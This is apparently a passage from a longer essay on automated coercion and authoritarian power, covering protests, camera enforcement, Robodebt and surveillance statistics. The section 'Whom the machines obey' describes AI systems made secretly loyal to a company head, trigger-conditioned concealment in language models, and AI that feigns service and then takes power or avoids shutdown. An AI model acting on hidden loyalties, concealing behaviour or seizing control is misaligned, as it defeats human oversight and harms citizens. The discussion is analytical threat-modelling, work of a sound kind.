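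Most of the army stayed loyal. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted or changed sides, but nearly all were from the lower ranks, and no large unit defected together. Soldiers live with their families on bases, where they hear mostly from one another, and a deserter may have to leave his wife and children behind. By the time many might have considered leaving, the conflict had become a civil war, and soldiers could not be sure the other side would spare them.

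The army did much worse at holding territory. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies launched an offensive in the north, and within about a year the army had lost two of its regional headquarters. A study the BBC published in December 2024 found that the army fully controlled only 21 per cent of the country, while ethnic armies and resistance groups held 42 per cent and the rest was contested. The junta still held the largest cities and most of the revenue.

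Myanmar's military was short of men and began enforcing a conscription law in 2024, and tens of thousands of young people fled or went into hiding. It also bombed towns it could no longer police, which required only a small number of loyal pilots and mechanics. In 2025 it recovered some ground with the help of conscripts, drones and Chinese pressure on its enemies. That December it began holding elections in the areas it controlled, without Suu Kyi's party.

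The strikes and boycotts therefore weakened the junta without removing it. It could not govern most of the country in any ordinary sense, but it could survive without doing so, because a ruler needs far fewer people to keep the capital, the gas revenue and the air force than to tax wages and run schools.

### Iran

Before its latest uprising, Iran had tried to make enforcement depend less on willing people. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed street cameras that used AI to detect women not wearing the compulsory hijab. Police also texted drivers, threatening to impound their cars if a camera or an informer had reported an uncovered woman inside.

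Many women went out uncovered anyway. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the technology was already failing to stop this disobedience before 2026. Cameras can record any number of violations, but officers still have to impound the cars, close the cafés and take the women to court. Easier detection therefore does little to prevent enforcement swamping if the capacity to punish remains limited.

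In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran's bazaar closed their shops to protest the collapse of the currency. By January, millions of people in all 31 provinces had joined what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The government cut off the internet, and its forces fired live ammunition into the crowds. Most of the killing took place on 8 and 9 January.

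The death toll is uncertain by a factor of about ten. The government acknowledged roughly 3,100 deaths, while a human rights news agency run by Iranian activists had confirmed about 7,000 by February. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the total may have exceeded 30,000. The highest figure is about one in every 3,000 Iranians. If three million people protested, it would be one in a hundred of them, and the killings were evidently enough to make the rest stop protesting.

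Iran's rulers had prepared for this kind of test since 1979, when they founded the Revolutionary Guards because they did not trust the army they had inherited. The Guards have their own ground forces, intelligence service and business empire, and they control the Basij, a volunteer militia that specialises in suppressing protests. Many Guards commanders could expect prison or worse if the Islamic Republic fell. The regime also used Shia militiamen from abroad, who were unlikely to have relatives among the protesters.

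The size of the protests suggests that the regime had lost its legitimacy among a large part of the population, though it kept a committed minority that included many of the men with guns. The bazaar strike cost the regime some trade and tax revenue, but oil exports, mostly to China, still brought in money to pay these men. Unlike Nepal's police and soldiers, they kept shooting. The cameras could not prevent the uprising, and the regime still needed thousands of people willing to kill to end it.

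## Automated enforcement in use today

Any enforcement system has to detect violations, decide what to do about each one, and carry out the punishment. Automated coercion means using machines for any of these tasks with little or no human labour. It is common in detection, less common in decisions and rare in punishment. Iran's hijab cameras, for example, automated only detection.

| System | Detection | Decision | Punishment |
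|---|---|---|---|
| French speed cameras | Automatic | Mostly automatic, though an officer signs off each fine | Fine by post; officials pursue those who don't pay |
| London's emission-zone cameras | Automatic | Mostly automatic | Penalty by post; bailiffs pursue those who don't pay |
| Australia's Robodebt scheme | Automatic | Largely automatic | Partly automatic, through deductions from benefits |
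| Chinese health codes | Partly automatic; staff took the swabs | Automatic, though officials could override it | Guards turned people away at doors |
| Facial recognition in African cities | Automatic | Police officers | Police officers |

A computer can punish someone without human help if the state already holds their money, such as a benefit payment or withheld tax, but arrests require people almost everywhere. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese police robots that recognise a wanted person and follow them until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire nets at them.

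### The French lorry toll

The French parliament approved a toll on heavy lorries almost unanimously in 2009. A satellite box in each lorry would calculate the toll on about 15,000 kilometres of road, and overhead gantries would check that the lorry had a working box. About 800,000 lorries were to pay, and public authorities expected €890 million a year after costs, according to *L'écotaxe poids lourds* (2017), a report by the state auditors, the Cour des comptes.

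In October 2013, before collection had begun, protesters in Brittany marched against the toll and started wrecking the equipment. By 5 November they had vandalised four gantries and 11 roadside radars, according to *French government scrambles to contain ecotax revolt* (2013), an AFP report. The four gantries were about 2 per cent of the country's 174, a total given by the Breton deputy Le Fur (2023) in *Portiques écotaxe*. The prime minister had already suspended the toll on 29 October. A year later the government also abandoned a smaller version and cancelled the contract.

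Technical tests in January 2014 found no major fault in the equipment, and the boxes could have calculated the toll without the damaged gantries. But lorry owners had to carry the boxes, and somebody had to stop those who didn't. The customs service created 309 jobs for the toll, 179 of them for monitoring and checks around the country, and the contractor employed another 210 people. Together that was about one person for every 1,500 lorries, and so few people could hardly have coped with a region that refused to cooperate.

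Cancellation cost the state €958 million in compensation and about €9.8 billion in expected revenue up to 2024. The public had defeated a conspicuous new toll, but the government replaced the money by raising the existing duty on diesel, which fuel companies collect and which needs no gantries. The auditors calculated that this would bring in €1.5 billion more than the toll between 2015 and 2024. In November 2018, the prospect of another rise in fuel tax set off the yellow-vest protests.

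### French speed cameras

In July 2018 the government had also lowered the speed limit on many two-lane country roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. Many rural drivers believed the government wanted the money from fines, according to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019). During the protests people painted, covered, burned and blew up the cameras.

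By January 2019 protesters had damaged 60 per cent of France's fixed speed cameras, according to a government figure in The Truth About Cars' *Protesters Have Damaged or Destroyed a Majority of France's Speed Cameras* (2019). The deputy Naegelen, in *Sécurité routière*, put the share at 75 per cent. The interior ministry replied to him in 2021 that vandals had destroyed 25 per cent, that 83 per cent of the damage was graffiti, and that crews had cleaned each painted camera within three days. The higher figures would therefore include cameras that were out of action only briefly. The ministry also said that the great majority of cameras kept working throughout. That is hard to reconcile with a December 2018 count in The Independent's *Gilets jaunes protesters 'destroy over half of speed cameras' in France*, which listed 250 of the 3,275 cameras as beyond repair and 1,500 as not working.

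The ministry's reply to Gouttefarde (2018) in *Dégradations des radars automatiques* lists 24,160 cases of light damage, 1,948 cameras heavily vandalised and 1,663 destroyed between January 2017 and January 2021, or about 19 incidents a day. Contractors did not finish replacing the destroyed cameras on ordinary roads until the end of 2020. They mounted the new ones 2.6 metres above the ground, but vandals had damaged dozens of these by August 2019. The police received surveillance cameras to watch the speed cameras, according to the ministry's reply to Cazenove in *La protection des radars fixes*, and courts sent some repeat offenders to prison. The speed cameras saved police work, but they now required repair crews, investigators and other cameras. The damage cost the state about €660 million over 2018 and 2019, mostly in lost fines, according to The Connexion's *France speed camera damage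 ‘cost €660m and death rise’*.

Some disabled cameras could still measure speed but could not photograph number plates. The interior minister said that they recorded four times as many violations in December 2018, according to Viewpoint Vancouver (2019), a blog about cities. Drivers on the wider network hardly changed their behaviour. Average car speeds at 50 points on country roads fell by 3.9 kilometres an hour after the limit changed, then rose by 1, according to ONISR (2020), the national road safety observatory. By November 2019, when many of the destroyed cameras were still missing, speeds were again 3.7 kilometres an hour below where they had started. It seems that drivers who used to brake for a camera stopped braking, and that most people otherwise drove much as before.

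In December 2019, however, 58 per cent of car drivers on these roads still exceeded the new limit of 80 kilometres an hour, according to the Préfecture de la Savoie, though at most 23 per cent exceeded the old limit of 90. Many drivers had slowed down a little, to a speed between the two limits.

Mediapart reported that officials blamed the loss of cameras for a 17 per cent rise in road deaths in February 2019, to 253. A single month is weak evidence, and 2019 as a whole had the fewest road deaths on record, according to an interior ministry answer in the Assemblée nationale. This may be because the lower speed limit prevented deaths that the loss of cameras would otherwise have caused.

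The ministry told Lelouis that damage to French speed cameras had returned to about its 2016 level by 2022 (*Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*, 2023). France kept the cameras but let local authorities restore the 90 km/h limit on many roads.

### London's emission cameras

London charges £12.50 a day to drive an older, more polluting vehicle in its Ultra Low Emission Zone, and cameras read the number plates. When the mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the zone to the outer boroughs in August 2023, opponents calling themselves Blade Runners cut cables, sprayed lenses and stole cameras. Police recorded nearly 1,000 such crimes between April and October; the planned network in outer London was about 2,750 cameras. Transport for London repaired or replaced the cameras and sent out vans carrying more cameras.

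Most drivers complied anyway. The share of vehicles in the zone that met the standard rose from about 92 per cent in June 2023 to about 95 per cent in the first month and nearly 97 per cent a year later. These figures come from working cameras, so they may miss drivers who chose routes with broken ones.

Vandals had a harder task in London than in France, where a driver could speed past a single broken camera without being caught. Even if vandals had broken half of London's cameras at random, a driver who passed four would still have had a 94 per cent chance of passing at least one that worked. Drivers who had already bought a cleaner car would also comply whether or not the cameras worked. The city paid grants to many people who scrapped old vehicles, and most drivers had never owned one that was liable for the charge. The scheme therefore needed to change the behaviour of less than a tenth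 of traffic, and its angriest opponents were a small part of that group.

### Robodebt

The cameras in France and London mostly identified vehicles correctly. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a computer to decide who had been overpaid, but the method of calculation was wrong. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, even though benefits depended on income in each fortnight.

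Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The scheme therefore treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully declared no income, and sent her a bill.

Staff had previously checked such mismatches, often by contacting employers. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, largely because recipients now had to find the payslips, which might be several years old. The agency deducted money from the benefits of many who could not find them, seized tax refunds, and passed other cases to private debt collectors.

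In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

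Punishing honest people weakens deterrence as well as goodwill. Suppose a false declaration carries a 30 per cent chance of a A$1,000 bill. Declaring honestly saves a person A$300 on average if honest people are never billed, but only A$100 if they have a 20 per cent chance of receiving the same bill. Robodebt multiplied the number of cases about fiftyfold, but much of the added capacity went to punishing people who had broken no rule.

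In Levi's theory, Australia's Robodebt scheme should have made people less willing to comply, because the government had broken its side of the bargain and treated contributors as free riders. Witnesses told the royal commission about fear, shame and lasting distrust. Their testimony is good evidence of lost trust, but it doesn't establish that any of them later declared less income. The government has since arranged for employers' payroll reports to feed into benefit claims, so even recipients who are less willing to comply now have less opportunity to misreport their income.

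### Do people accept a computer's decision?

Robodebt would have been unlawful even if clerks had done the averaging by hand, so it is a poor guide to how people would react to automation that worked. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that accuracy would not be enough, because people also want decisions to follow rules they recognise, for reasons they can understand, with some way of challenging them. On this view, a correct decision that nobody can explain to them looks arbitrary. Abiri relies on Tyler's work on fair treatment rather than on new experiments.

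Experiments disagree on how people judge automated decisions compared with human ones. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, Americans thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at allocating shifts but less fair at choosing whom to hire. Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed a Dutch national sample in 2020 and found that people often rated automated decisions in health, justice and the media as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Most of these studies, like the vignettes about policing, measure what people think of automated decisions rather than whether they obey them.

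Speed cameras satisfy some of Tyler's ingredients of fairness but not others. A camera applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't insult drivers, but they can't explain themselves to it. In a 2008 study of British drivers' views of speed cameras, Helen Wells found that many felt unjustly treated for this reason. Their complaint suggests that automation harms willingness to comply least where circumstances hardly matter, as with a toll, and most where people feel they have something to explain.

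Adding a human reviewer may not help much. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six systems in use, from American number-plate readers to a Russian system called Sfera. They find that formal human oversight can achieve nothing because operators don't follow the procedures.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments that fear protest may care less about fairness than about whether surveillance deters protesters. The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023) by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it, in the quarter after unrest.

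It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought most had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. They found that favourable weather increased unrest less in prefectures that had already bought a lot of the software. If such weather normally brought ten extra protests, for example, but only four in those prefectures, the difference of six would be a rough measure of what the software prevented.

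They acknowledge that this does not measure the effect directly. They allowed for differences in wealth and other factors, but a local government that buys cameras after a riot may also send more police, bribe the organisers or censor the news reports used to count protests. Still, the result is evidence that surveillance can discourage protest, at least in a country with plenty of police to act on what the cameras record.

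Part of the cameras' effect may come from what people believe about them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates could never tell whether the guard was watching. They expect fear to turn into anger once people see the system fail.

### Health codes

During the pandemic, Chinese phone apps automatically gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on test results, travel and contacts. A red code could confine someone to home. Enforcement still required people at almost every entrance, including the guards and shopkeepers who checked codes at stations, offices and markets.

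In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to complain that they had been unable to withdraw their savings since April. Their health codes turned red although they were not infected. An official investigation found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the authorities disciplined five of those responsible. A few people with access to a database had restricted the movements of more than a thousand others without arresting anyone.

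The trick didn't work for long. On 10 July about a thousand depositors protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat them. The next day the authorities promised to start repaying the smaller depositors. The misuse also damaged a system that depended on guards and shopkeepers believing that a red code meant infection.

Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the end of China's zero-covid policy as a larger failure of the same kind. In November 2022 crowds in many cities protested against lockdowns, and on 7 December the government dropped most restrictions. They argue that rigid automated rules had created grievances until the government had to loosen the rules abruptly, and that a system built to track individuals could not contain a mass protest. But the lockdowns were also very expensive, and the virus was spreading faster than officials could contain it,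 so the protests probably hastened a decision the government would soon have had to make anyway. The authorities later detained some of the protesters, which was much easier than stopping the crowds.

### African cities

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on cameras, facial recognition and number-plate readers, mostly from Chinese companies, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which summarises a report from Britain's Institute of Development Studies. Nigeria spent over $470 million and Mauritius $456 million, which comes to about $2 per Nigerian and $360 per Mauritian.

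The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. In Mozambique, they found cameras where the political opposition was concentrated. According to ADF Magazine, none of the 11 countries gives people an adequate remedy when the system makes a mistake.

Bencherif argues in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that such systems rarely need to punish anyone, because people who know they are being watched stay at home. Kenya is a difficult case for this argument. It spent $219 million, the third-highest total, yet in June 2024 young protesters stormed parliament in Nairobi and the president withdrew the tax bill they opposed. Activists interviewed for Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) believe the telecommunications company Safaricom helped clandestine police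 units track protesters, many of whom then disappeared. Safaricom says it shares customers' data only as the law requires. If the activists are right, the police used technology to find protesters but still needed officers to abduct them.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance can't reliably identify a ruler's opponents before they act. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. If officials set the threshold low, they harass innocent people and provoke a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

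The rarer opponents are, the larger the share of a system's flags that are mistaken. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an opponent who poses a real threat, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of both threats and non-threats. In a city of a million, the system flags 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat.

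At the police ratio of England and Wales, such a city would have about 2,360 officers, so ten thousand false alarms would mean roughly four alerts each. That might be manageable once, but if a new scan produced as many every day, the officers could do nothing else.

Better AI can change this arithmetic by reducing the false-alarm rate, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change it and that better AI only moves the problem. The table assumes that the system still catches 99 of the 100 threats.

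| Innocent people flagged | False alarms in a city of a million | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 99% |

A system that raised one false alarm per million people would flag very few innocent people. A system with a 1 per cent error rate could get much closer to this if officials ran a second check on everyone it flagged. If the second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since someone with unusual habits may look suspicious in both phone and travel records.

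Some facial-recognition programs make only about one false match per million comparisons when both photographs are good. That is a lower standard than one false alarm per million people, because checking a million passers-by against a list of 100 wanted faces takes 100 million comparisons and would produce about 100 false matches. Matching faces to a list is also a different task from predicting who will rebel, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, because the police already know whom they are looking for.

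Their argument that people adapt is stronger. If half the city's 100 opponents leave their phones at home and meet in person, the system may miss them, even if it rarely flags the innocent. Officials may also distort the data by hiding unrest or inventing threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Some future rebels also have nothing to hide yet. In Kuran's model of revolution, most protesters join only after others have, so a perfect record of their behaviour the day before might give no warning.

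False alarms restrain a regime only if it fears a backlash or can't spare the officers to act on them. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state has interned huge numbers of Uyghurs, a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, according to leaked government documents. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. They were evidently willing to lock up large numbers of people who had done nothing, but they needed guards to do it. In about a year from the summer of 2016, Xinjiang advertised some 100,000 security jobs.

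## Could automated coercion replace cooperation?

AI might eventually do the work of Xinjiang's guards, the clerks who pay them, and the workers whose taxes pay the clerks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize a country and hold it. Strikes might fail because AI workers could replace the strikers, and the ruler could later replace even the allies who helped him.

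They have in mind AI that surpasses human experts and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, that company could run between one million and ten billion artificial workers.

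*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how long such a regime could last. Finnveden and his colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it began with uncontested military and economic power. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that developers will have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it.

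Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of the state without a coup. Governments would automate tax collection, policing and the courts because machines were cheaper or rival countries were doing it, and each step might look like an improvement.

Together these works suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A regime needs people for information about its subjects, for administration, for force, and for production or the revenue it brings.
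2. Machines could supply all four.
3. The machines would obey the ruler.
4. The ruler could contain any remaining sabotage at a price he was willing to pay.

If all four are true, a regime could keep running after its people had withdrawn their cooperation. Sharp would have called the list of needs too short, since he also counted authority and habits of obedience among a ruler's sources of power. But a ruler values these because they lead people to work, pay and fight for him. If machines replaced all of that, he would lose little when people stopped believing in him.

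Taking power also requires much less help than keeping it. Davidson and colleagues report that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, 60 removed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and 150 overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, though French troops put him back within days. Coups like these succeed when nobody else intervenes. A few hundred robots might therefore be enough to capture a presidential palace, but the new ruler would still need people or machines to run the country.

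### Information and administration

Machines already do much of the surveillance of people. Better machines would also ease the calibration dilemma, because a ruler who could easily investigate false alarms would have less reason to worry about raising them.

Administration is largely reading, writing and deciding, which AI agents can do at a computer. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. For example, the IRS audits about three in every thousand tax returns. A government with enough AI auditors could audit every return, or every return filed by its critics.

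A state that replaces clerks with software may become dependent on its supplier. Veitch (2025) notes in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, described the company's mission as becoming the US government's central operating system. A few hundred engineers at such a company could have the bargaining power that tens of thousands of officials once had.

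### Living on oil

Oil states can raise a lot of revenue without taxing many people. Political scientists call countries that depend on such income rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a precedent for states funded by AI, because a government has less reason to listen to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes.

Equatorial Guinea fits this description. Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979, oil money began to arrive in the 1990s, and he was still president in 2025. Moroccan soldiers guarded him for many years, and most of the population stayed poor. Oil does not always have this effect, since Norway has a great deal of it and is democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980 autocracies with oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over much longer periods,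 found in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them more autocratic.

Oil production still needs some workers, and they can be powerful. In the autumn of 1978, about 37,000 Iranian oil workers went on strike, roughly one in a thousand Iranians. Output fell from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the shah fled in January. Huge protests and a wavering army also helped bring him down, but the strike cut off the money he needed to stay in power.

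Hugo Chávez survived a similar strike in Venezuela in the winter of 2002 to 2003. He dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company, nearly half its staff, and restarted production with soldiers, retired workers and loyal employees. Most of the lost output returned within months, though the company had lost much of its expertise. Chávez had purged the army after a failed coup the previous April, so the strikers could not count on the soldiers to join them.

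An oil state depends on tens of thousands of specialists rather than millions of taxpayers, and each specialist has far more bargaining power than a taxpayer. If machines also did the specialists' work, the state would have no domestic workers left who could strike.

A country that got most of its income from AI might depend more on foreigners than an oil state does. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. A ruler who fell out with his suppliers could keep running his existing chips for some years but would find it hard to replace them.

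### Force and repairs

Machines are much better at killing people than at arresting them. In Ukraine, drones have caused most recent casualties, and some can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target a person has chosen. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. Infantry still matter, and a reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that drones and riflemen fight together on both sides.

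Police work is harder for a robot. An officer making an arrest may have to climb stairs, distinguish the suspect from his brother, and get the suspect out alive through a crowd of neighbours. In September 2023, New York's police began testing a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, but withdrew it after a few months. It could not use the stairs or arrest anyone, and officers had to accompany it. Robots have since improved, but even where China's police use them, officers still make the arrests.

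A regime that depends on its people's taxes and labour mainly needs to fine, search and arrest them, because killing them ends both. Machines that can only kill are therefore most useful to a regime that wants only to kill its people or drive them out.

Robots that could do a whole officer's job might be very cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour in 2025 and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced. If a human officer costs $20 an hour and a robot does the same work for $1, a ruler could buy the 4.2-fold increase in capacity that a wholly unwilling population might require and spend about a fifth as much as before.

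Robots also need people to keep them working. Around 2011, the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people, including mechanics, pilots and analysts, to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Small drones need far fewer people, and AI can take over much of the flying and analysis, but people still have to replace broken rotors and dead batteries.

Suppose a ruler has 50,000 police robots and each breaks down on average once every 100 days. That makes 500 breakdowns a day, so 500 mechanics can keep the whole force running if each repairs one robot a day. If all the mechanics walk out, about half the robots will still be working ten weeks later, whereas a human police force is gone the morning its officers refuse to turn up. The ruler would have ten weeks to bribe, threaten or replace 500 people, and he could have filled the jobs with his own relatives from the start. If the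 robots could repair one another, he would not depend even on the mechanics.

### Whom the machines obey

Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, regard this as an important safeguard against an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. They fear that governments will replace these people with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that obey the law only when breaking it would harm their masters too much. These agents cannot go to prison, so the threat of prosecution would not restrain them as it restrains human officials.

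*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case from Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court, in which a president orders SEAL Team Six, a special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. The SEALs would have a legal duty to refuse and could face prosecution if they obeyed, but a team of AI henchmen might simply carry out the order.

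O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use AI agents for policing, prosecution and similar work only if the agents refuse to break a core set of laws, even when ordered to. Congress could make this a condition of funding. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them any rights. They cite Tyler's research as evidence that people comply partly because they accept what the law requires. In effect, they want developers to give AI agents a disposition to obey the law that governments cannot guarantee in people.

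Law-following robots would restrain a president who breaks the law much more than a ruler who writes it. A dictator with an obedient parliament can legalise curfews, confiscation and mass detention, and the robots would then enforce them more faithfully than many policemen. Even good laws may not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people perform them but could do great harm when AI performs them at superhuman speed or scale. For instance, a law that lets an officer watch a public street might also let a machine watch every street in the country at once.

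A ruler could also deceive the machines. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less information than humans about their surroundings, which would make them easier to fool with false reports. A colonel in the capital can usually tell whether a foreign army has invaded it, but a robot may have only the information headquarters sends it. A ruler with his own advanced AI could use it to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept. If he controlled their training, he could remove the constraint.

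The machines might instead obey someone other than the ruler. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could make a system secretly loyal to himself and have it pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps design, until some of them are running an army. Researchers have already trained language models to conceal a behaviour until a particular signal appears. Davidson and colleagues considered such deception crude and easy to discover in 2025, but they expect more advanced AI to make it harder to detect. A ruler who can't examine the machines himself has to trust the engineers who do, just as Hume's sultan had to rely on his mamluks.

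Automated coercion would also be vulnerable to hackers. After Belarus crushed mass protests in 2020, a group of anonymous computer specialists called the Cyber Partisans broke into interior ministry systems and leaked police data. In January 2022 they disrupted the state railway's computers. The government survived, but robot police that took orders over a network would have given the hackers a much better target.

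Machines built to the same design also tend to fail together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could correct random errors by asking many AI systems to judge a question and following the majority's answer. Suppose each of eleven systems has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a forged order. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will accept the order only about six times in a million. But if all eleven share the flaw that lets the forgery through, the vote adds no protection. A hacker who finds a common flaw may therefore be able to take over a whole automated army at once, without having to win over each battalion separately as someone bribing human soldiers would.

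Buying robots from several makers would reduce this risk. Davidson and colleagues recommend it to democracies because it also makes a coup harder. A dictator would gain some protection too, but he would have more suppliers to watch.

Veitch expects these weaknesses to leave authoritarian states less secure than before. He argues that AI systems can multiply and move across borders, and that no state can frighten them, imprison them or make them loyal to the party. They would also make many citizens angrier by putting them out of work. The inability to punish machines matters less than he suggests, because a ruler can switch off and retrain a machine without needing to frighten it. It would matter a great deal if the AI had its own goals and could avoid being switched off. Davidson and colleagues also consider such a case, in which someone seizes power with the help of AI that only appears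 to serve him, and the AI then takes power for itself.

Rulers may not wait until such problems are solved. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that, contrary to an earlier prediction, society has not rejected autonomous agents despite the lack of a credible way to make them safe. A dictator would also compare the machines with the people they replaced. Milošević's police ignored an order to fire, so he might have considered a robot that failed once in a thousand orders a great improvement.

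### Mines, robots and riflemen

If the machines did obey, the ruler would still have to protect his mines, power stations and factories from sabotage. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that gunpowder contributed to modern democracy, because rulers who needed mass armies had to keep ordinary men willing to fight. Factories that produce smart weapons could end rulers' dependence on these men. The essay predicts that governments may find mass protest easy to ignore, although individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems.

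One commenter objected that pikes, longbows and guns had surpassed the armoured knight by about 1500 without bringing democracy. The objection is a good reason to doubt the essay's account of the past, but its prediction about robots could still be right.

Most of the debate below the essay was about whether robots could hold territory. A sceptic argued that occupying a place where people reject the government is harder than winning battles, because insurgents choose where to strike and the occupier has to guard everything. In the sceptic's view, no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace the people living there. A defender of the essay replied that a regime living on minerals and robots does not need to convince anyone and needs only enough robots to hold the mines that supply the materials for more robots.

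Another participant noticed that the two largely agreed about how such a conflict would work. They disagreed about how often the exception would apply, which depends on how willing rulers are to kill or displace a population.

Nigeria's experience supports doubts that coercion can replace cooperation. From 2006, militants in the Niger Delta blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, and at the worst points the country lost roughly a third of its oil output. The army could not guard thousands of kilometres of pipe. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and went on to pay monthly stipends to about 30,000 people, and attacks fell sharply.

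Cheap robots would change the terms of a settlement like this. Suppose a mine earns 100 a year, guarding it costs 30, and sabotage still does 20 in damage. The ruler keeps 50, so he would pay the local people up to 50 a year to leave the mine alone. If robots cut the cost of guarding to 5, he keeps 75 without a deal and would pay at most 25. This halves the local people's bargaining power, but they keep some as long as they can do damage. If driving them out would cost him 40 once, and the mine would then need no guards, he may not offer them anything.

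In the past a ruler needed many willing people to coerce a population. In February 1944 Stalin's secret police deported nearly 500,000 Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia, most of them within about a week. The operation used around 100,000 troops, or one for every five people deported. A ruler with enough obedient machines would not have to find 100,000 men willing to carry out a deportation.

Democracies have also been willing to displace people. Between 1968 and 1973, Britain removed the whole population of the Chagos Islands, at least 1,500 people, to make way for an American military base. The islanders were easy to remove because they were few and had no means of resisting.

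The same technology could also help the saboteurs. One commenter imagined one future in which the decisive fighter was a young engineer with a drone, and another in which it was an executive with a multibillion-dollar AI model. A cheap drone that can cross a fence and hit a transformer makes every power line harder to protect. If attack stays cheaper than defence, the cost of guarding a mine might not fall from 30 to 5, and could rise.

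### Four regimes

How much damage people could still do by withdrawing cooperation depends on how far automation has gone.

| What the regime has automated | Whose help it still needs | What withdrawal could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Police, soldiers, officials, workers, taxpayers | Swamp enforcement, cut revenue, or topple the ruler if his forces refuse orders |
| Surveillance and force | Workers, taxpayers, and technicians who maintain the machines | Cut revenue and, more slowly, wear down the machines |
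| Surveillance, force and production, amid a hostile population | Perhaps some technicians and foreign suppliers | Very little by strikes, but sabotage could raise costs |
| Everything, with no need of people and no serious threat from them | Nobody | Nothing |

Iran in January 2026 was close to a regime that has automated only surveillance. Its cameras recorded women without headscarves, but people still did the shooting. Such a ruler can use surveillance to identify organisers before a crowd forms, which may prevent many uprisings. Once a crowd has formed, he still depends on people to use force against it, as earlier dictators did.

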